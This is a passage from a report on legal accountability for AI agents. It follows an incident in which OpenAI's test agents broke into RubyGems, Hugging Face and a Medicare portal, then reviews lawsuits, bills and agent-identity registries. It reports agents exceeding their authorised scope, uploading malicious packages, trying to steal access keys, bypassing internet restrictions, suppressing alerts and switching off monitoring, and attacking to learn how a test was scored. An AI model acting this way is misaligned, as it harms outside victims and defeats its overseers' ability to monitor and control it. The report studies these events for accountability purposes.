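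In two other cases the victim took far longer to find out. On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later.

RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the programming language Ruby, waited longest. In May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, and RubyGems had to close new registrations for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that agents published another 88 packages between the reopening of registrations and 18 June. The agents did this to collect publicly available documents from British local government websites.

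| Victim | Harm began | Who connected it to OpenAI | Victim learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 10 September | 84 days |
| RubyGems | 11 May | Outside researchers | 11 September | 123 days |

The researchers, a non-profit group called the Nightingale Collective, noticed that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the packages also used the same retrieval methods as a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, described their tasks as benign and said it would keep investigating, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers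 say*. They add that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

The agents had also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys. The RubyGems team has found no evidence that they succeeded, but the researchers can't rule it out.

People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never contacted them about the attack. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that, if they are right, either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs four months later, or it knew and chose to say nothing. The public evidence doesn't show which is true. The first explanation is more innocent, but it would mean that a company with complete records of its agents could not reliably trace their actions to itself.

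Outsiders needed four months to connect OpenAI with an attack that RubyGems had announced on 12 May, even though OpenAI is one of the best-known companies in the world and can't drop its name and start again under a new domain. Agents can be anonymous even when their operator is famous, so OpenAI's chance of facing consequences for any one incident was well below 100%.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

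California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

They are partly talking about different things. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that didn't exist. But by 5 July staff knew that agents in this same test had used a previously unknown weakness to break into a system they had no permission to control. An operator who knows this can expect the agents to break into another system, and should at least consider that it might belong to a stranger.

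OpenAI's logs contained an even closer precedent. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task had found six Hugging Face users' credentials online and used them to create files on the site. Staff may not have read those records until after the attack in July, so the logs show that OpenAI could have found out about the incident beforehand, but not that anyone had.

The staff's decision to resume testing is partly defensible. The break-ins they knew about had happened inside OpenAI's research systems, and they had spent two days fixing the weaknesses involved. Security teams also receive many false alarms, so the important alerts look more obvious afterwards. That defence is stronger for the network scanning of 27 June than for 5 July, when the agents had demonstrably taken over a service.

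OpenAI blocked the routes that its agents had used, then restarted the tests with models that were good at finding new routes. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it repaired only the system behind its 2011 error. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI was running the same test in early and late July, but it responded more strongly to the second incident. In early July, staff resumed testing within two days of finding that agents had taken over an internal service. After learning later that month that agents had attacked another company, they removed ExploitGym entirely, and by 25 July they had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. The stronger response seems to be because the agents had harmed an outsider, who now knew OpenAI was responsible.

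But by then the agents had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Any company would want to stop that, even if no outsider had complained. Some of the clean-up seems to have begun before staff linked the activity to Hugging Face, so attribution can't explain all of the clean-up.

The later steps have other possible explanations too:

| Step | Date | What else could explain it |
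|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training models for release | Announced 18 August | Concern about how well its next model could hack |
| Restart of its largest planned training run | 28 August | Better safeguards, or competition with other laboratories |
| Stopped a training run after an agent got past its internet restrictions | 20 September | A need to regain control of its own systems |
| Pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | Repeated technical failures, or political pressure |
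| Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |

The August dates come from *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September. Before it announced the pause, OpenAI had said it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. So it would have had a reason to strengthen its controls even if nobody had traced the July attack.

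News reports disagree about what prompted OpenAI's pause in training in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* links it to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved a model that had failed internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a two-week pause.

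The new incident on 20 September can count for or against OpenAI. An agent again reached the internet without permission, less than a month after the restart. But OpenAI stopped this run, whereas in June the on-call staff let one continue. Under a procedure OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June.

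That rule is the clearest example of added care, and it holds staff responsible for how they respond to a warning, whether or not anyone was harmed. It still depends on the warnings reaching them. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

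It is hard to know how much of this to credit to attribution, because the attack gave OpenAI two reasons for care at once. It proved that such incidents could happen, and it gave OpenAI more to lose from another one. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors increased checking more clearly than a reminder of responsibility did, and OpenAI received both.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

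Anthropic, a rival laboratory, offers a rough way to separate the two. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had found the breaches by reviewing its own tests. One model had published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems.

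Nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of these break-ins. Anthropic learned what to look for in its records from the attribution of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, though that attribution didn't make Anthropic's own agents any easier to trace. This suggests that publishing an account of one operator's failure can make other operators more careful, even if it doesn't change their chance of being caught.

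Fear of exposure could also explain the disclosure. After July, every victim of an unexplained automated attack had reason to suspect an AI laboratory, and a company that confesses first usually gets better treatment than one exposed by an outsider. The RubyGems researchers later showed that exposure by outsiders was a realistic worry.

Anthropic also changed its practices. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth break-in. Before the review, though, the earliest of its incidents had gone unnoticed or undisclosed for about three months, even though Anthropic was no harder to identify in April than in July.

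### Lawsuits, inquiries and the bill

In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, City & State PA (2026) reports. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed at the end of that month that it was investigating several AI companies. But the commission's investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

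California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, claiming that the company's testing had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

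The state wants $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a thirtieth of the fine on Steve Kramer for the New Hampshire calls. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, misleading statements or people affected. The state's other demands probably matter more to OpenAI. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

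At the start of December the suit was two weeks old, and no court had ruled on it. Any penalties would go to the state, as Knight's went to the US Treasury, and would not repay Hugging Face or RubyGems for their staff's work. OpenAI's technical report describes helping affected companies but doesn't mention compensation. OpenAI did add Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for cybersecurity work, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That would help with the refusals that had slowed Hugging Face's investigation.

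Hugging Face seems to have been forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

No individual appears to have answered personally for the attack. OpenAI's report refers to "on-call response staff" without naming them, and news coverage of the California suit mentions no claim against an executive or employee. The Florida Attorney General's Office has made such a claim in a separate lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, asking the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

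### Answerable before the attack and after it

P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that the episode is a success for corporate liability, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and California therefore knew whom to sue. OpenAI's conduct also supports this view. The company told Hugging Face the day it found the connection, admitted it publicly the next day, gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and changed how staff respond to alerts. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator took six days to come forward and has never given a name.

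But all of that happened after the harm. OpenAI had the same wealth and reputation when its staff let the test continue in June and when they resumed testing on 7 July. It also had a formal duty to be careful, because it had signed a binding agreement that included security commitments when Bonta approved its restructuring in 2025, according to Politico reporting cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

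OpenAI was also quickest to come forward to Hugging Face, which had published an account of the attack, gone to the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. RubyGems, which had little evidence pointing to OpenAI, heard nothing from it for four months. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face before learning about the server name, which counts in its favour, but a company that expected to be found out would have behaved in much the same way.

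The case therefore supports the claim that a known operator will repair the damage and tighten its rules once someone has connected it with a harm, but gives little evidence that being known makes the operator careful beforehand. One of OpenAI's planned changes might encourage that earlier care, because it concerns the company's own staff. OpenAI says it will specify who has the authority to pause or end an activity when agents misbehave. On 27 June the on-call staff only advised on whether to stop. Someone who had to make that decision and record the reasons under their own name might have asked what else the agents could reach.

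## Laws and registries that tie agents to an answerable party

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and lawmakers want operators to be that careful before such an incident. Some of their measures determine who pays when an agent does harm, and others create a record of who runs it.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Who must be identified, and to whom | Liable for what | Is lack of foresight a defence? |
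|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Nobody | Harm already covered by existing law | Often |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Bill | Nobody | Hacking by agents | Probably for operators, less so for developers |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Bill | The provider to a federal regulator, the human operator to the provider | Breaches of the provider's duties | Unclear |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Bill | A foreign developer's legal representative, to the public | Harm from defective AI products | Depends on the claim |
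| Estonia's agent identity codes | Announced plan | A responsible human, probably to the state | Nothing new | Left to existing law |
| China's agent-identity layer | Voluntary, with launch planned for the third quarter | The agent's owner, to a legal authority that demands the name | Nothing new | Left to existing law |

### Blaming the agent

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no registry and no new kind of claim, so a victim still has to find the defendant and prove a case under ordinary law.

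The statute expressly leaves other arguments open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If the stranger at the gym could sue Andrew in California, Andrew couldn't argue that the agent had decided on its own to cancel the booking. He could still argue that no reasonable user would have expected a booking assistant to do that. Both arguments rest on nearly the same facts, and a competent lawyer would choose the one about foreseeability. Andrew could also blame the supplier whose booking software let one member cancel another's place.

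The argument that AB 316 removes was already weak. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide from an American law firm, explains that a leading summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every state also has a law under which software can commit its user to a contract that no person has reviewed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers.

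The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California law, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by claiming that an AI did it. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has responded by citing its published technical report, its slower development and the model it held back. These arguments concern how responsibly OpenAI behaved, and AB 316 doesn't restrict them.

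### Paying for a harm nobody expected

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so cause a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Failing to imagine the cancellation would not excuse Andrew if most users would have thought of it, but he would owe nothing if hardly anyone would have. Under strict liability, he would pay for the harm no matter how careful he had been.

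Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a lost place costs the stranger $50 and an agent like Andrew's deletes somebody's booking once every 50 tasks, so the average harm is $1 per task. A prompt asking Andrew to confirm the plan takes 20 cents of his time and prevents nine in ten of these deletions. Suppose also that every victim finds him and collects.

| Average cost per task | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
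|---|---|---|
| Harm to strangers | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Andrew's cost under negligence, if the harm was unforeseeable | $0 | $0.20 |
| Andrew's cost under negligence, if the harm was foreseeable | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Andrew's cost under strict liability | $1.00 | $0.30 |

If the harm is foreseeable, both negligence and strict liability make the prompt worth using. Under negligence, Andrew pays only for the prompt because he has taken reasonable care, and strangers bear the remaining 10 cents. Under strict liability, he bears that too, so he will stop giving the agent tasks worth less than 30 cents to him. If no precaution worked, strict liability would make him give up every task worth less than $1, while negligence would let him continue them all.

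But Andrew responds to these figures only if he knows them. If he believes the agent never deletes other people's bookings, he expects to pay nothing without the prompt and 20 cents with it, whichever rule applies. Under strict liability, the stranger would get $50 and Andrew would learn of the risk after the first deletion, but the rule could not have made him foresee that deletion.

An insurer might foresee more than the operator does. A company that insured 10,000 such tasks a month under strict liability would pay $10,000 for about 200 deletions, and would soon require the prompt. Insurance helps only if operators buy it, and those with few assets have little reason to.

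The standard of care in negligence also rises as a risk becomes better known. After ABC News reported the gym case, the next user whose agent deleted a stranger's booking had a weaker claim to be unaware of the risk, as lawyers did after *Mata v. Avianca*. Courts mostly reserve strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, so most people who run a personal AI assistant will probably, if sued, be sued for negligence.

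### A hacking bill for agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, generally applies to people who meant to get into a computer without permission, so carelessness is not enough. An agent can break in without anyone intending it, because it may pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope (Alston & Bird, 2026). No court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

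One clause of the statute covers people who recklessly cause damage. Ballard Spahr suggest that a prosecutor could use it against someone who told a powerful model to exploit software weaknesses and deliberately switched off its safeguards. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to cover these cases, and Congress had not passed it by 9 November. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable, both civilly and criminally, for failing to build reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that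 the agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

"Had reason to know" is an objective standard, so a developer that never tested its agent for hacking ability could not rely on its own ignorance. The operator's test is harder to interpret because, in that description, the agent has to be reckless, and a court can't examine a program's state of mind as it would a person's. Hawley had earlier written that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. If the bill uses the word in that sense, an operator who never imagined the hacking has a defence.

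A test based on what the operator knew can also reward people for not monitoring their agents. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to answer comments without asking. An operator who gives the same instruction to an agent that later hacks someone can truthfully say they did not know about it. It would be better to hold operators to the "reason to know" standard too, at least if they run agents as a business.

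Andrew would probably be safe under either reading. His agent exploited a flaw in a booking system, which is close to hacking, but he had no reason to think it would. The existing statute also limits civil claims to people who have lost at least $5,000, far more than a place in a gym class is worth.

Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing that developers who expected to be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. He offered no evidence, but the claim is modest and probably true. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison. A prison sentence would affect an executive personally, whereas shareholders bore most of Knight Capital's loss. But prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew, which gets harder the further the executive is from the people who watch the agents.

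### Registering agents and their providers

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced as S. 5051, would help victims find the unknown operator of an agent that acts for users on large online platforms. Neither AB 316 nor the hacking bill does this. Under the Act, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could represent anyone, and keep real-time records, visible to users, of what those agents do (DLA Piper, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the provider would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

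In exchange, the platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. The FTC could deregister providers with repeat violations, according to a summary of the draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Deregistration would cut off a provider's customers from the largest sites, so the threat of it should make providers careful whether or not anyone sues. As with signed web requests, this would mainly put pressure on the company that supplies the agent.

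The records might do more than the registration to make the operator careful. A user who can see what an agent is doing can supervise it more easily, and one who has never thought about cancelled bookings might notice one in the list. In the gym case, the user would have seen the record only after the stranger's booking was cancelled, and a gym is unlikely to count as a large platform anyway.

The bill defines a provider as an entity that operates or offers such agents. Read literally, that might include someone who runs OpenClaw at home. That person would then have to register with a federal agency to let the agent shop on a large site. Identifying the operator still wouldn't settle every dispute, because the bill doesn't establish when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

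Registration can also help victims sue a company abroad. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before they offer an AI system there. The attorney general would publish a registry of these representatives, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Without such a representative, a victim may know which company to sue but have nowhere to deliver the lawsuit. The registry would not show who was using the company's agent.

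### Estonia's codes for agents

The Estonian government plans to register AI agents by giving them identity codes, which it has called personal codes, the same term it uses for the numbers it gives people. The codes are meant to let someone authorise an agent to do particular things, keep a log and withdraw the permission later. Each agent would be tied to a responsible human.

At present, a person who wants an agent to use a government service has to give it their credentials and PIN. The agent can then do everything its owner can, and the service can't tell them apart. In *AI agents need collars, not passports*, an opinion piece for Estonia's public broadcaster, Mõtsküla agrees that this is a problem but thinks an identity code is the wrong solution. The code would identify the agent without establishing what it may do or who is responsible for its mistakes. He would instead give the agent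 a limited, revocable permission that points to its owner, like a tag on a dog's collar, because a passport suggests that its holder has a standing of its own.

He concedes that limited and auditable authorisation is "exactly right", so his disagreement with the government is partly about a name. But the name could matter in court, because if people come to treat an agent as responsible for itself, its owner can blame it. He notes that Roman law avoided this with slaves by treating them as property and attributing their acts to the owner. An owner who appointed a slave to run a business or a ship had unlimited liability for it.

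The objection is most persuasive when the state is the operator. Estonia plans to use agents that read citizens' data and fill in forms for them. If the tax board's agent enters the wrong figure, the state is responsible, but a citizen may be told that no official made the decision. Giving the agent an identity code would make that excuse easier to use, and naming an official would make it harder, though the official might have had no more control over the figure than the citizen.

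Mõtsküla would make the agent's acts legally the operator's own, supported by signed logs that the operator can't disown. He would also make containment a duty, so that missing guardrails, poor monitoring or the lack of an off switch would each be a fault. The operator could no longer defend itself by saying nobody could have foreseen the harm.

This is the most useful of his proposals for an operator like Andrew. An operator can restrict a booking agent to its owner's bookings without predicting that it would delete a stranger's place. The proposal also resembles process accountability, because an operator would answer for missing safeguards as well as for the result. Courts would still have to decide how much containment is enough, and a home user can't build controls that the agent's software doesn't offer. For the harm that remains, he suggests compulsory insurance for agents with substantial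 authority.

### How China splits an agent's identity record

China has built a national system that links an agent to a verified owner without revealing the owner's identity to the websites the agent visits. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called split-knowledge binding. The lead author works for the technology company Red Date, and the others work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the system's launch and includes no measurements of its performance in use.

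The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds one half of the record. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the other. For an individual owner, linking an agent works like this:

1. The owner opens SIC's application, which sends them to the ministry's identity service. The service verifies who they are, including by checking their face.
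2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number and confirms that the person is real. It doesn't send the name. Another service would receive a different number for the same person, so the two services can't use the numbers to compare records.
3. SIC gives the owner a digital identifier. The owner installs a piece of connecting software beside the agent, and the agent generates a pair of keys.
4. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a credential linking it to the owner's identifier. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number.
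5. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it belongs to a verified owner. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

The ministry can now match the reference number to a name, and SIC can match it to the agent, but neither has the other's information. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority takes the service's record to SIC and compels it to disclose the reference number. The authority then compels the ministry to disclose the matching name, and is the only party that ever holds both the name and the link to the agent.

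A thief who copied one database, or a curious employee at either agency, would learn little. The owner verifies their identity only once, and linking a second agent requires only another key and credential. If the owner is a company, the system checks its identity against national registration data for organisations instead of using the ministry's service.

The system is voluntary, and the pressure to use it depends on how many services demand the proof. He and colleagues say that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it, because owners knowingly accept accountability when they link one. That may describe how the system records responsibility, but it would be a bad rule for courts, because the operators who most need watching could avoid responsibility by never linking their agents.

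An operator could also pay someone else to register. The trace would then lead to a real person, but one who had no control over the agent and perhaps no money. He et al. expect a black market in such owners, as has happened with other systems that require real names, and they admit that verifying a person only once makes this kind of trade easier.

### Privacy and conditional disclosure

Operators with nothing to hide can still have good reasons not to be named publicly. Sites could profile a person from what their agent looks for, as they could with signed web requests. He et al. argue that platforms have repeatedly used people's identities to exploit them, and that individuals and small businesses have a legitimate interest in keeping their identities private. MJ Rathbun's operator had a further reason to stay anonymous, because strangers online were ready to punish whoever they thought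 the operator was.

Conditional disclosure addresses much of the privacy concern. A shop can sell to a customer's agent without learning the customer's name, so it has no name to leak or sell. If the agent commits fraud, a court can still find the owner. Chan and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in which a trusted intermediary holds the identity.

Splitting the trace between two Chinese agencies protects a Chinese job seeker from a nosy website much better than it protects a dissident from the police. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical control stops the authorities from improperly compelling both of them. The system doesn't notify the person whose name it reveals. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see the whole trace.

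He and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this. They compare their design with two alternatives. Under the European Union's digital wallet, people choose what to reveal each time, which gives them more control but lets them reveal nothing. Under a threshold scheme, a name stays encrypted until a set number of separate parties cooperate. They concede that this resists abuse better, although the state would probably appoint the parties. They also say nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts can't be shown to restrain the authorities, and they leave open whether China meets that condition.

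Conditional disclosure also weakens the threat to a careless operator, because a victim can't look up the owner and has to persuade an authority to begin a trace. The police might do that for a stolen pension but probably wouldn't for a deleted gym booking, and an operator who understands this will worry only about serious harms. The gym could still ban the agent by its identifier without learning a name, but the owner could then link another agent, and the gym might not be able to tell that both had the same owner.

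### Agents that copy themselves and delegate

A registry works most simply when one agent has one owner and does its own work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how easily that arrangement can fail, using a fictional example set in 2030. A householder accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out a group of small Qwen agents, while the household's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs list a Claude agent that nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

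They distinguish thin identity, which ties each action to a human, from thick identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting agents with stable goals. Thin identity can still work after a good deal of copying. If all 18 Claude agents carry the householder's tag, investigators can find the householder without deciding whether they are one agent or 18. The Chinese system works this way when sub-agents share the parent's connecting software. Because they also share the parent's keys, a signature identifies the right owner but not which copy acted.

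That is a nuisance for an operator who wants to know what went wrong, or to stop one faulty copy and leave the rest running. Delegation to other people's agents is a bigger problem. In the story, the Qwen agents consulted an outside mapping service, whose operator says it only passed on data from users. The householder, the mapping service and the model vendors could each reasonably claim that someone else's agent made the bad decision. A court can't assess anyone's negligence until it knows which agent acted and who sent it.

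Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an agent risks liability and so would, other things equal, prefer that its actions be hard to trace. They think it is millions of times easier to start a new copy of an AI model than to steal a person's identity. Traceability could therefore lead some operators to put effort into hiding instead of supervision, and voluntary tags would do little to stop them.

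An agent might eventually have no owner to find. Lopez imagines one that has sole control of a cryptocurrency wallet and has copied itself to a rented server, though he says nobody has documented such a case. He mentions the Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched on 10 November 2026 to do for agents roughly what the domain name system does for websites. It could help people find an agent's owner only if someone had registered the agent.

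Arbel and colleagues argue that even perfect "thin identity", which ties an agent's actions to a human, would leave many harms unprevented. Owners often can't predict what their agents will do, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They therefore want the law to give agents their own incentives through "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. Every action an A-corp took would need its digital certificate, which would identify the owners. The A-corp would pay damages for its own wrongs, and its AI managers would take care because they need its money and computing power to pursue their goals.

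Mõtsküla objects to giving agents legal standing for nearly the same reason, since everyone above an agent that holds its own assets could use it to avoid liability. An A-corp with $200 in its account would recreate Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Its owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but that would depend on what they could have foreseen. It is also far from clear that agents would respond to fines as companies do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, and the threat of losing money might not have deterred them.

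### Contracts that make the customer responsible

When a business runs an agent on another company's model, a contract may decide which of them pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Consumers face similar terms. Mõtsküla reports that the retailer Target treats anything its shopping agent buys as a purchase the user authorised.

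These terms bind only the people who accept them, so an outsider harmed by the agent can still sue the provider if the law allows it. But if the customer asks the provider to share the cost, the provider can rely on the contract to refuse, and customers who have read the terms may not bother to ask.

The customer can supervise the agent to some extent. It chooses the task and decides which accounts and tools the agent can use, so it can withhold a password or set a spending limit. But it can't retrain the model, and it may have no way of knowing that the model made the same mistake for another customer last week. The provider can find such patterns and correct them for everyone, but it has less reason to if its contracts make customers bear the cost of the mistakes.

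An operator can't realistically read everything its agent does. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators in September that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A small business that rents an agent is unlikely to supervise it better than the companies that build agents. In the deterrence formula, the business faces a high chance of paying and has few ways to reduce the harm, so it will either stop using the agent or accept the risk of liability.

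Making the provider pay for everything would create the opposite problem, since customers could hand out passwords carelessly. A sensible division would make the customer responsible for the access it grants and the provider responsible for how the model behaves within it. The AI LEAD Act would put more of the liability on the provider. According to another summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, while a business that deploys an AI system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which seems aimed at terms like these. Warner's bill would not let anyone waive a provider's duties.
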